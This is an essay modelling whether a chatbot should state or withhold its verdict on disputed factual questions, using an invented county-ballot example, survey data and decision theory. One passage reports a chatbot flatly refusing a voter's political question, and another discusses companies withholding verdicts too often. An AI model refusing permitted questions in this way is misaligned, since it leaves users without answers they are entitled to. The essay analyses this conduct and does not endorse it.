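# Should an AI State or Withhold Its Verdict on Disputed Facts? Expected-Value Models of Accuracy, Deference and Reach

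## The choice between giving a verdict and withholding it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answer questions for a large part of the world's internet users, including questions about disputed facts. On such a question, a chatbot can say which answer is correct or decline to say. Expected-value models compare the two choices by estimating how many people would end up believing the truth under each. The models need only a few inputs, chiefly how often the chatbot is right, how often people would have been right without it, and how readily they accept its answers.

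The definitions below use an invented example. A week after an election, a post claims that one county counted more ballots than it has registered voters, and a million people ask the same chatbot whether this is true. The chatbot could reply, "No. The county counted 412,000 ballots and has 530,000 registered voters. The post relies on an old voter roll." Or it could reply, "Several commentators say the count exceeded the number of voters, and county officials reject this. The election office publishes the official figures."

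The reply that begins with "No" gives a *verdict*, the system's statement of which answer to a disputed factual question is correct. The reply about commentators and officials is an example of *withholding*, because it lists the views without choosing one. A flat refusal also counts as withholding. Adam Johnson, a voter in West Virginia, recalled that an earlier attempt to discuss politics with ChatGPT ended in "I can't help you with that", according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). Even six paragraphs of background count as withholding if they never tell the user whether the county overcounted.

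Real replies do not always clearly give or withhold a verdict. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied requests from January and February 2026 in which users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, whether a post was true. Across the 24,439 posts with an answer, Grok called 40.0% true and 37.9% false, gave a mixed answer on 20.0% and declined on 2.1%. A mixed answer may be a verdict (the claim is half right) or a way of avoiding one, and a model with only two possible answers cannot represent it.

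### The quantities

*Reach*, written N, is the number of people who receive the same system's verdict. In the county case N is one million.

*AI accuracy*, written a, is the share of the disputed questions at issue on which the system's verdict is true. Suppose it is 0.65, meaning the system is right on 65 of every 100 questions like the one about the ballots. Accuracy must be measured on these questions in particular, because a chatbot that almost never errs on capital cities may err often on viral claims about elections. On any single question, everyone who adopts the system's verdict is right or wrong together.

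*Baseline accuracy*, u, is the share of users who would believe the true answer if the system withheld its verdict. In this example, u is 0.6. After the chatbot declines to give a verdict, some of the million users search the web, ask a relative or open a rival chatbot, and others give up. In the end, 600,000 correctly believe that the county did not overcount, 250,000 believe that it did, and 150,000 are in *suspended judgement*, meaning they hold no answer and would say "I don't know" if asked.

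The baseline should be what people would have believed if the AI had withheld its verdict, rather than what they believed when they typed the question. If only 450,000 had the right answer when they asked, a comparison with that figure would credit the verdict with 150,000 people whom a web search would have corrected anyway. Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) quotes a New Jersey voter who would go to a chatbot first but then check other sources, so her baseline is what she would have learned from those sources.

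There is experimental evidence that the choice of comparison matters when measuring a chatbot's effect on beliefs. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 1,147 UK residents research political topics such as immigration and climate change using either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Participants rated their belief in true and false statements before and after. Both groups moved towards the truth by almost the same amount, with an estimated difference of 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Comparing the chatbot group only with its own starting point would have attributed the whole movement to the chatbot.

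The trial probably makes the baseline look better than it is, because its participants were told to do research, while a user at home who gets no answer may just close the app. It also used models from 2024, and a newer chatbot with web access might beat a search engine. A user who leaves one AI system without a verdict may also get one from another, since search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results.

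*Deference*, written d, is the probability that a user adopts the system's verdict in place of their own answer. If d is 0.4, 400,000 of the million users adopt the chatbot's verdict on the ballots and 600,000 keep their own answer. The value of d has to describe the people who ask, because they differ from the general public. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) puts trust in news from chatbots at 44% among people who use them and 17% among people who don't. Trust is only a rough guide to deference, but a poll of the general public would probably understate how often users defer.

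Using a single number for deference means assuming that people follow bad advice as readily as good. Two separate rates avoid that assumption. *Uptake of correct advice*, h, is how often a user who is wrong switches to a correct verdict, and *uptake of wrong advice*, f, is how often a user who is right switches to a wrong one. If h is 0.5, a correct verdict changes the minds of 125,000 of the 250,000 people who would have believed the post. If f is 0.2, a wrong verdict misleads 120,000 of the 600,000 who would have been right. The two counts are nearly equal, even though h is much higher than f, because more people could be misled than corrected.

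### What the models count

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a chatbot's verdict has a 65% chance of being true and 400,000 people adopt it, the expected number who get the truth from the chatbot is 260,000, although the actual number will be either 400,000 or zero.

Add the 600,000 people who do not defer, and assume that deference is the same whatever a person would otherwise have believed. The expected results are then:

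| | True belief | False belief | Suspended judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot withholds | 600,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 |
| The chatbot gives a verdict | 620,000 | 290,000 | 90,000 |

Someone who counts only true beliefs will prefer the verdict, which produces 20,000 more of them. Someone who subtracts false beliefs from true ones will prefer withholding, by 350,000 to 330,000, because the verdict leaves 60,000 fewer people undecided but 40,000 more with a false belief. So a model has to include a value for how bad it is to be wrong compared with being undecided, and that value varies with the question. A false belief about the county's ballots may send angry people to the election office, which doubt rarely does. When the question is whether a flood will reach a particular street tonight, a resident who can't decide may fare no better than one who wrongly stays put.

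### Who marks the answer

All of this applies only to questions with a true answer that somebody can eventually find out. The question about the county's ballots qualifies, since officials can count ballots and voters, and a court can order them to count again. Whether the county *ought* to have accepted late ballots does not qualify. Nor does a factual question whose evidence no longer exists, because nobody could ever tell whether the verdict was right.

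Even on questions that qualify, accuracy is hard to score because people often disagree about who should judge the answer. Both sides would accept the same thermometer for the boiling point of water, but people who believe the post about the ballots tend to distrust the election office. If a researcher checks the chatbot against that office's figures and reports a high score, these people will take the score as evidence that the chatbot repeats officials. Researchers therefore use substitutes for the truth.

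Expert consensus is the most obvious standard for scoring a chatbot's accuracy, but specialists can be wrong together. Most doctors were wrong about the cause of stomach ulcers until two Australian researchers traced the majority of them to a bacterium in the 1980s. A chatbot trained on the textbooks of 1980 would have repeated the mistake and been scored as correct. Using consensus also limits the test to easier questions, where the dispute is mostly among the public. A good score on those is weak evidence of accuracy on questions that divide specialists.

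Professional fact-checks cover the viral claims that experts ignore, but fact-checkers often disagree. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand hired three fact-checkers to rate 188 posts. Grok's verdicts matched a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other at nearly the same rate, which Wack and Warren give as 59.3%. If two checkers mark claims true or false, and err independently and equally often, then 59.3% agreement implies that each is right about 72% of the time (0.716² + 0.284² ≈ 0.593). A chatbot that never made a mistake would therefore score only about 72% against either of them, and less if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes.

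Some of the disagreement comes from the rating scales. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses a scale with six steps from "True" to "Pants on fire", plus a label for claims with too little information. To get a single accuracy figure, someone must decide whether "Half true" counts as true or false.

Published fact-checks are also a skewed sample of the claims people ask about. Wack and Warren cite counts in which "True" and "Mostly True" ratings made up 11% of articles at the fact-checking site PolitiFact and 29% at Snopes. Among the posts that X users questioned and Grok rated plainly true or false, Grok rated 51.4% true. That share depends on Grok's own verdicts, so it doesn't establish how many of the posts were actually true, though a check against a second AI system, Perplexity, gave a similar share. If it is roughly right, a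 chatbot that tends to answer "false" would be more accurate on a test built from fact-checkers' archives than on its users' questions.

The remaining substitute is to wait for an answer. A recount may settle the dispute over the county's ballots in a month, and the researcher can then grade the chatbot's verdict with some confidence, at least in the eyes of people who trust the recount. Other questions stay open for decades, and by the time they are settled the company will have retired the chatbot that answered them. The questions settled quickly are probably the easier ones, so a score based on them would overstate the chatbot's accuracy.

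These problems directly affect the choice between stating a verdict and withholding it. In the county case, stating the verdict produces more true beliefs than withholding it if the system's accuracy is 0.65 but not if it is 0.60, and two honest markers could easily differ by that much.

### How many people ask

A million people asking about one claim is a modest assumption, since that is less than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI said at a press briefing in December 2026 that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (Mediasat, 2026). *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 49% of US adults said they had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024.

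Far fewer people use chatbots for news or politics. In the same survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten US adults search for information with chatbots, while 13% get news from them. In the countries the Reuters Institute surveyed, 10% of people use a chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, and only 1% call it their main source. About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them to judge how reliable a source is.

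The most direct evidence of people checking disputed facts comes from elections. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's midterms. Of these, 71% were checking the accuracy of things they had heard or read elsewhere. That is a little under 6% of adults, or about 15 million people if the country has about 265 million adults. In Britain, Luettgau and colleagues estimate that as many as 13% of eligible voters used a chatbot for political information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 election.

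On X, users' requests to AI bots for fact-checks are public, so researchers can count them without relying on anyone's memory. Renault, Mosleh and Rand found 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. A later version of their study lowers the count to 1,555,275. According to Indicator, "Is this true?" was the most common message Grok received in its first six months on the platform.

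So a verdict on a disputed public fact could already reach many millions of people in one country, though they are a small share of all chatbot users. The surveys probably miss some of them, since people who read an AI summary at the top of a search page may not think of that as asking a chatbot.

### The positions

Those who favour stating a verdict argue that withholding it does not prevent error, because users are left with whatever false beliefs they would have held anyway. One argument for withholding applies to people who decide together, such as voters. When many of them copy a single source, their mistakes stop cancelling out, and the majority can become less reliable even while the average member becomes more so. Another argument for withholding is that people who can get a ready verdict investigate less, so the shared knowledge on which later answers depend shrinks over time. Those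 who favour selective answering want the system to use a rule to decide which questions or users get a verdict.

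## The basic calculation, and why the number of users does not change its sign

The simplest model treats everyone who asks as alike. After a verdict, the share d who adopt it are right with probability a, and the others are right with probability u, as they would have been anyway. The expected share of people with a true belief is therefore:

(1 − d)u + da

Withholding would have left that share at u. The difference is d(a − u) per person, and for all users together it is:

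N × d × (a − u)

In the ballot case, N was one million, d was 0.4, a was 0.65 and u was 0.6, so the formula gives the same 20,000 extra true beliefs as before. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in all the worked cases below.

Only one of the three factors, a − u, can be negative, so giving a verdict raises the expected number of true beliefs if the AI is more accurate than its users would have been without it, and lowers the number if it is less accurate. The break-even accuracy is u. An AI that is right 55% of the time would help people who would otherwise be right half the time, while one that is right 90% of the time would harm specialists who would otherwise be right 95% of the time.

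Deference affects the size of the gain or loss but not its direction. The group's final accuracy is an average of u and a, so it always lies between them. Users who can't spot the AI's mistakes would therefore do best to defer completely or not at all. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this rule from earlier research on automation: if the errors are random and undetectable, people should always follow an AI that performs better than they do on average, and never follow one that performs worse. According to *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), people who do better with AI advice than they would alone, but worse than the AI alone, are probably relying on it too little. The million users in the ballot case are in this position, since they reach 62% when full deference would have given them 65%. Few of them could know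 that, because nobody has told them a or u.

### Why reach cancels out

A chatbot's correct answers spread as far as its mistakes, so having a billion users rather than a thousand is not in itself a reason to be slower to give verdicts. With the ballot figures, the expected gain is 20 true beliefs among a thousand users, 20,000 among a million and 20 million among a billion. If a were 0.55 instead of 0.65, the verdict would reduce the expected number of true beliefs by the same amounts. Reach is neutral in the sense that no value of N turns a gain into a loss.

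The number of users does change how much is at stake, and so how much it is worth spending to find out whether a exceeds u. A careful test of the chatbot's accuracy costs about the same for a thousand users as for a billion, but the wrong policy loses a million times as many true beliefs with a billion users.

When people share one source, they all go wrong together, which makes the result more variable but does not change the average. If the verdict on the ballots is true, 160,000 people who would have believed the post or stayed undecided now hold the right answer. If it is false, 240,000 people who would have been right are now wrong or undecided. With weights of 0.65 and 0.35, the average is a gain of 20,000. If each of the million people had consulted a separate adviser of the same accuracy, with errors independent of the others', the gain would almost always have been close to 20,000.

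### When the AI and its users make the same mistakes

In the simple model, the expected gain from giving a verdict doesn't depend on whether a chatbot and its users make the same mistakes, even though the chatbot can't correct mistakes it shares. They may well be wrong about the same things, because they learn from many of the same newspapers and websites.

To see why, consider when a verdict can change whether someone is right. It can help a user who is wrong when the AI is right, and it can harm a user who is right when the AI is wrong. If people adopt true and false verdicts equally often, the gain per person is:

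d × [P(user wrong, AI right) − P(user right, AI wrong)]

The first term plus the probability that both are right equals a, and the second term plus that same probability equals u. The first term minus the second is therefore a − u, however often the errors coincide.

This example again uses a = 0.65 and u = 0.6. If the errors are independent, the AI is right and the user wrong 26% of the time, and the reverse happens 21% of the time. If the errors overlap heavily, the figures might be 7% and 2%. The gap is five percentage points in both cases, so with d at 0.4 the gain is two extra true beliefs per hundred people. But about 19 people in a hundred go from wrong to right or from right to wrong when the errors are independent, and fewer than 4 do when they overlap heavily.

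### When users can tell good verdicts from bad

The result about shared mistakes holds only if people are as ready to accept a false verdict as a true one. If they are not, h (uptake of correct advice) and f (uptake of wrong advice) have to replace d. The gain per person is then:

P(user wrong, AI right) × h − P(user right, AI wrong) × f

If the errors are independent, this equals (1 − u)ah − u(1 − a)f, which is positive when:

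h/f > [u/(1 − u)] / [a/(1 − a)]

The right-hand side divides the odds that the user is right by the odds that the AI is right. A user who is right 80% of the time has odds of 4 to 1, and an AI that is right two-thirds of the time has odds of 2 to 1. A verdict from this less accurate AI still helps if users accept true verdicts more than twice as readily as false ones.

Solving for a gives the break-even accuracy:

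uf / [uf + (1 − u)h]

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same accuracy formula and reports an h of 0.34 and an f of 0.20. If u is 0.70, break-even accuracy is 0.14/0.242, or about 0.58. The AI can be 12 percentage points less accurate than its users and still do no harm on average, because users reject most of its mistakes.

The advantage reverses if people accept wrong advice more readily than correct advice. With h at 0.20 and f at 0.34, break-even accuracy rises to about 0.80. An AI that is right 75% of the time would then lower its users' accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, even though it is more accurate than they are. People could accept wrong advice more readily if the false answer is a familiar and plausible story while the true one sounds odd. The same could happen if people who are wrong hold their view stubbornly, perhaps for political reasons,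 and people who are right have never thought much about the question.

Once h and f differ, it also matters whether the AI and its users make the same mistakes. The gain per person can be rewritten as:

f(a − u) + (h − f) × P(user wrong, AI right)

The first part is the simple model with f as the rate of deference. The second is a bonus for discernment, which depends on how often the AI is right and the user is wrong. Suppose u is 0.70 and a is 0.65, with h and f again at 0.34 and 0.20. If errors are independent, the AI is right and the user wrong 19.5% of the time, and the verdict raises users' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. If their errors overlap so much that this happens only 2% of the time, the verdict lowers users' accuracy by 0.7 points. An AI that shares its users' misconceptions therefore needs an accuracy closer to theirs before its verdicts help them.

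The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues provides a rough check on the formula. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI was 86% accurate overall, but the researchers chose equal numbers of reviews on which it was right and wrong, so it was 50% accurate on the reviews participants saw. Participants who saw the bare prediction had an h of about 0.30, an f of about 0.28 and an accuracy of 55.5% before the advice. If errors are independent, the formula predicts that their accuracy would fall by about 1.2 percentage points. It fell by 1.6.

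Another group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI. For them, h was about 0.39 and f about 0.31. The formula predicts a rise of 0.7 points, and the actual rise was about 2.5. In both groups, the formula gets the direction of the change right but its size only approximately. Anyone who had used the AI's overall accuracy of 86% would have predicted a large improvement in both.

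Changing how an AI presents its advice may mostly change how often people follow it, with little effect on how well they tell correct advice from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time, and participants followed it more often under some presentations than others. For each percentage point increase in how often they followed correct advice, they overrode wrong advice about 0.88 points less often. If agreement with the AI had risen equally for correct and wrong advice, the drop would have been one point. Final accuracy still rose because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so overriding would have had to fall by more than three points for each point gained to reduce accuracy. These rates include people who already agreed with the AI, so they are not the same as h and f.

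*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar-looking formula that can mislead here. It covers yes-or-no decisions in which overriding the AI means choosing the opposite answer. If people follow 70% of the recommendations of an AI that is right 70% of the time, and can't tell which ones are correct, the formula gives a final accuracy of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The simple model gives the same result when u is 0.5 and d is 0.4, meaning that 40% of people adopt the verdict and half of the remaining 60% agree with it by chance. But well-informed people who ignore a verdict will often agree with it anyway when it is correct, so using the formula for them would make the AI's effect look worse than it is.

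### People who would otherwise have no answer

To put a price on being wrong rather than undecided, let a true belief be worth 1, suspended judgement 0, and a false belief −c, where c is the cost of being wrong. If the chatbot withholds, a share r of users are right, a share s are in suspended judgement and the rest are wrong. (The r here is the same quantity as u.) If everyone is equally likely to defer, the total gain from a verdict is:

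N × d × [(1 + c)(a − r) − cs]

Setting this to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

r + s × c/(1 + c)

Suppose that without the AI's verdict, 30% of users would be right, 30% undecided and 40% wrong. If a false belief is as bad as a true one is good, c is 1 and the AI's accuracy must exceed 0.45 for its verdict to help. If a false belief is nine times as bad, the threshold is 0.57. As c grows, the threshold approaches r + s, here 0.60, but never exceeds it. Even if only false beliefs counted, the verdict would help as long as the AI was wrong less than 40% of the time.

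If nobody would have suspended judgement, s is zero and c drops out of the break-even formula. Everyone is then either right or wrong, so each extra true belief also means one fewer false belief. A higher c increases the gain when a is above r and the loss when a is below r, but the break-even point stays at a = r. How bad an error is therefore affects the decision only through people whom the verdict might move out of doubt.

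The fraction c/(1 + c) also appears in research on when an AI should admit that it doesn't know. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) considers tests that award 1 point for a correct answer, give 0 for abstaining and deduct L points for an error. On these tests, answering raises the AI's expected score only if its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), notes that some national exams have used such penalties to discourage guessing. It suggests penalties of 1 and 9, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and 90%.

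The test threshold is the special case of the break-even formula where r is 0 and s is 1. It is the right threshold for a chatbot's verdicts if every user would otherwise have had no belief. That is rarely true of a disputed question, because some users would have believed the falsehood anyway. The table compares the no-belief case with two mixed groups.

| Cost of a false belief (c) | Everyone undecided | 30% right, 30% undecided, 40% wrong | Ballot case: 60% right, 15% undecided, 25% wrong |
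|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.735 |

If the penalty c is 9, the AI should stay silent on a test unless it is 90% sure, but an accuracy of 0.74 is enough to help the people asking about the ballots. If c is 1, the ballot case requires higher accuracy than the test, because most of its users would have been right without the AI. At the chatbot's accuracy of 0.65, giving a verdict in the ballot case is worthwhile only if c is below 0.5.

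No formula gives the value of c. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests AI systems that answer questions from a company's documents, sets the penalty at 4, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less damage than inventing the weight limit of a lift. They also note that OpenAI's guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't quantify the gaps. That ranking means c is above zero, but the break-even accuracy in the ballot case could still be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.75.

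The formula also assumes that undecided people defer as often as everyone else. They probably defer more, since they have no answer to give up. If they deferred twice as often, they would count double in the calculation. In the group with 30% undecided, break-even accuracy would barely change, from 0.45 to 0.46, if a false belief did as much harm as a true one did good. If the harm were nine times the good, it would rise from 0.57 to 0.65.

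### When users differ in knowledge and deference

Real users vary both in how much they know and in how readily they defer. Return to counting true beliefs, and let each person have their own d and u. That person's expected gain is d(a − u). Averaging over everyone gives:

mean d × (a − mean u) − Cov(d, u)

The last term is the covariance of deference and baseline accuracy, which is the average of d × u minus the average of d times the average of u. It is positive if the people who defer most also tend to know most. If they tend to know least, the covariance is negative, which adds to the gain because the verdict mostly influences the people who need it.

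Suppose half the users are well informed, with a baseline accuracy of 0.9, and half are poorly informed, with a baseline of 0.5. The AI's accuracy is 0.75, slightly above the users' average of 0.7. Its verdict can only lower the accuracy of the well-informed half and raise that of the poorly informed half.

| Deference of the well informed | Deference of the poorly informed | Change for the well informed | Change for the poorly informed | Average change |
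|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.060 | +0.100 | +0.020 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.015 | +0.150 | +0.0675 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.090 | +0.025 | −0.0325 |

With equal deference, the verdict adds 20,000 true beliefs per million people. If the well informed mostly keep their own answers and the poorly informed mostly defer, the gain more than triples to 67,500, although average deference falls from 0.4 to 0.35. The covariance is −0.05, which contributes 50,000 of the 67,500. If instead the well informed mostly defer and the poorly informed mostly keep their own answers, the verdict reduces the number of true beliefs by 32,500 per million people, even though the AI is more accurate than the average user.

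The break-even accuracy is therefore the average of u weighted by deference, which is 0.70, 0.56 and 0.84 in the three rows of the table. A survey that measured only what the typical user knows would give 0.70 in all three rows.

Differences between users can also produce a gap between h and f, even when nobody can recognise a bad answer. In the second row, each person accepts true and false verdicts equally often. But the people who start out wrong come mostly from the poorly informed half, who defer a lot, and those who start out right come mostly from the half who rarely defer. Across all users, h is 0.52 and f is 0.28. In an experiment, those rates would seem to show that people detect the AI's errors, when they may only know the limits of their own knowledge.

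The AI's accuracy may vary by topic too. For instance, it may be better on science than on local politics. In that case, the gain also includes the covariance of d and a, which is positive if people defer most on the topics where the AI is most accurate.

### How reach could still matter

All of these formulas multiply an average per person by N, so reach stays neutral in each of them. That depends on the total value being proportional to the number of people who are right, wrong or undecided. Some harms don't work that way. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that angry crowds will gather at the election office if more than 300,000 people believe the county overcounted. Using the same shares as in the ballot case, the number of people who believe it would be:

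| People asking | Verdict withheld | True verdict | False verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25,000 | 15,000 | 55,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 550,000 |
| 1,500,000 | 375,000 | 225,000 | 825,000 |

With 100,000 people asking, no crowds form whether the chatbot gives a verdict or withholds it. With a million, withholding prevents crowds, while giving a verdict creates a 35% risk of them. With a million and a half, withholding makes crowds certain, while giving a verdict cuts the risk to 35%. Accuracy and deference are the same in every row, so the preferred policy depends on reach alone, and greater reach doesn't always favour withholding. Majority decisions also depend on a threshold.

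Competition can also break the proportionality. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers, such as employers screening applicants, use the same algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method any one of them would have used alone. Two employers can't both hire the same person, so an employer whose first choice has gone may benefit more from a fresh assessment of the remaining candidates than from taking the next name in the same flawed ranking.

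Later work suggests that this loss is usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models firms that each choose between a shared algorithm and their own less accurate human adviser, and concludes that the damage is "not that bad". *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) adds that a single algorithm could pool the information of many separate ones and match or outperform them. The objection also concerns what people do with their beliefs when they compete. It doesn't affect a simple count of true beliefs, because one voter's true belief about the ballots doesn't prevent others from holding it too.

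Reach can also matter indirectly, if a, u or d changes as a system spreads. Suppose a chatbot with an accuracy of 0.75 starts out with 500,000 well-informed users, whose baseline is 0.9, and later gains 500,000 poorly informed users, whose baseline is 0.5. If everyone's deference is 0.4, its verdicts at first reduce the number of true beliefs by 30,000. After the expansion, their net effect across all one million users is a gain of 20,000.

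Accuracy could rise or fall as the audience grows. A very popular chatbot is a more attractive target for people who plant false stories online for it to repeat, but its owner also has more money and more user complaints to help correct it. If accuracy in the ballot case fell from 0.65 to 0.59 as the audience grew from a million to a billion, a gain of 20,000 true beliefs would become a loss of 4 million. The baseline could also fall if the friends and websites that people would otherwise consult start repeating the chatbot's answers. Someone averse to risk might prefer withholding at large reach even when a is above u, because one false verdict would stop 240,000 people in every million from believing the truth, all at the same time.

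## The case for stating: silence leaves users with their own errors

Those who favour stating verdicts argue that withholding one harms everyone it would have corrected. In the ballot case, a true verdict would give the right answer to 160,000 of the million users who otherwise would have a false belief or none. If the chatbot reaches that verdict but withholds it, those users stay wrong or undecided. With ten million users, the number rises to 1.6 million, so on this view a large audience makes silence worse.

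Users who read a list of views and go on believing a false post are hard to notice, because they have no false statement from the AI to complain about. A user who was given a false verdict can post a screenshot, and a newspaper can write about it. A company that learns of its mistakes mainly through complaints will probably withhold verdicts more often than it should.

### The advocates

The British philosopher Dan Williams made a broad version of the case in "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", an essay that *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dates to 3 March 2026. He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the public, and that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, "shift influence back towards expert opinion" (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Part of his explanation is that companies selling expert-level intelligence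 risk their profits and reputations if their products give out falsehoods.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, calls LLMs "a converging kind of media", because they learn from similar text and give most people similar answers. His example is an immigration agent's fatal shooting of a woman in Minneapolis. Elon Musk, whose company built Grok, claimed that she had tried to run people over, but when users asked Grok about the footage, it told them she had not. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* adds that when chatbots are wrong, they err "toward mainstream consensus, not fringe positions".

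These writers predict what chatbots will do to public opinion, and none of them sets a rule for individual replies. But their prediction depends on chatbots stating verdicts, because a chatbot that answered every disputed question with an even-handed list of views would give experts no more weight than anyone else.

They also concede that agreement isn't the same as truth. Matthews compares LLMs with the three television networks that dominated American news in the 1960s, and says those networks converged on a slanted consensus. In 1961, CBS fired a correspondent for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were protesting segregation in the South. So the case for stating depends on the chatbot being more accurate than what its users would otherwise believe, not on how many people it brings into agreement.

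### Whether withholding is neutral

A list of views leaves in place whatever people have already heard, which helps whoever spread their version first. It looks neutral only because the chatbot adds no claim of its own. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (2025) argues that nobody can avoid taking a position on a political topic, since even the moderate middle is a political position. Something similar holds for facts, since listing two views on the ballots suggests that both are still open, which is misleading if the official figures settle the matter. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) includes "false balance on settled questions" among the failures that simple tests of political bias miss.

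Silence may also benefit a government. In *The silence of the LLMs*, Urman and Makhortykh (2025) investigated whether the safeguards in three companies' chatbots help censor information that the Russian regime regards as harmful.

Balance is easier to justify on questions of value than on questions of fact. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 people in the United States rate AI replies on 20 controversial issues. Replies with one short paragraph for each side most often came closest to high and equal approval from both. The researchers chose issues that depend on values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions like whether the climate is changing. On a question of fact, a reply in the same format could please both sides while leaving one side with a false belief.

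A critic can accept all of this and still hold that causing a false belief is worse than failing to correct one. The expected-value models omit that distinction, but it is easy to add. In the ballot case, the verdict gives the right answer to an expected 104,000 people who would otherwise have lacked it (65% of 160,000) and leads an expected 84,000 who would have had it to the wrong one (35% of 240,000). Stating is better unless an error the chatbot causes counts at least 1.24 times as much as one it fails to correct. If the chatbot were 90% accurate, the numbers would be 144,000 and 24,000, and a caused error would have to count six times as much. The objection therefore weakens as the chatbot's accuracy rises.

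### Good's theorem

The strongest theoretical support for stating comes from a 1967 note in which the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected payoff. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer odds based on everything they know to odds based on the jockey alone. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson had published closely related arguments in 1931.

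Suppose a user is 60% sure that the county did not overcount, and that being right is worth 1 and being wrong 0. The chatbot is right 80% of the time whichever answer is true, and the user knows this. Before reading the reply, the user can assign a probability to each combination:

| | County did not overcount | County overcounted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says "did not" | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Chatbot says "did" | 0.12 | 0.32 |

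Without the verdict, the user has to pick one column for both rows. The better choice is "did not", which is right with probability 0.48 + 0.12, or 0.60. With the verdict, the user can pick the larger number in each row, which is right with probability 0.48 + 0.32, or 0.80. Choosing separately in each row can never do worse than choosing one column for both, and Good's proof generalizes this result.

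If the chatbot is right only 55% of the time, the top row becomes 0.33 and 0.18, and the bottom row 0.27 and 0.22. "Did not" is now the better choice in both rows, so the user keeps their own view whatever the chatbot says and is still right 60% of the time.

In two-answer cases like this one, a rational user ends up with their own accuracy or the chatbot's, whichever is higher. The gain therefore can't be negative, whereas in the simple model the gain, N·d·(a − u), can be. In the earlier population, half the users are right 90% of the time and half are right 50% of the time. If they all deferred 40% of the time to a chatbot with an accuracy of 0.75, average accuracy would rise from 0.70 to 0.72. If they all used the verdict rationally, the well informed would ignore it, the poorly informed would follow it, and average accuracy would reach 0.825.

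The theorem holds for any payoffs, including a heavy penalty for being wrong. If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, a user should stay undecided until they are 90% sure. The 80% chatbot can raise the user's confidence to at most 86%, so the user stays undecided and is no worse off. A heavy penalty for error is therefore no reason to withhold a verdict, because the user already takes the penalty into account.

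Even the 55% source helps a little. On average, the user gives the true answer a probability of 0.520 (0.6² + 0.4²) before the verdict and about 0.525 after it, although they never change their answer. *The principle of predicted improvement*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, connects this kind of improvement with Good's result.

David Blackwell, an American statistician, proved a more general result in the early 1950s. According to *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), every rational decision-maker, whatever their prior beliefs and stakes, finds one source at least as good as another exactly when the second is a noisy version of the first. The 55% chatbot is a noisy version of the 80% one, since randomly reversing 5 in every 12 of the better chatbot's verdicts would lower its accuracy to 55%.

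Silence is the extreme case, in which the reply is the same whatever the evidence shows. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) describes the claim that new information never has negative value as a simple case of Blackwell's theorem. Under the theorem, every source ranks at least as high as silence, although many pairs of sources can't be ranked against each other. For example, one chatbot may be better at recognising true claims and another at recognising false ones.

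### What the theorem assumes

Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* lists Good's assumptions, which are that the agent maximises expected utility, revises beliefs by the rules of probability, gives up nothing to get the evidence and doesn't change the facts by looking at it. A verdict on the county's ballots meets the last condition, because the officials have already counted them. A verdict that a bank is about to fail might not, since users who read it could start a run on the bank.

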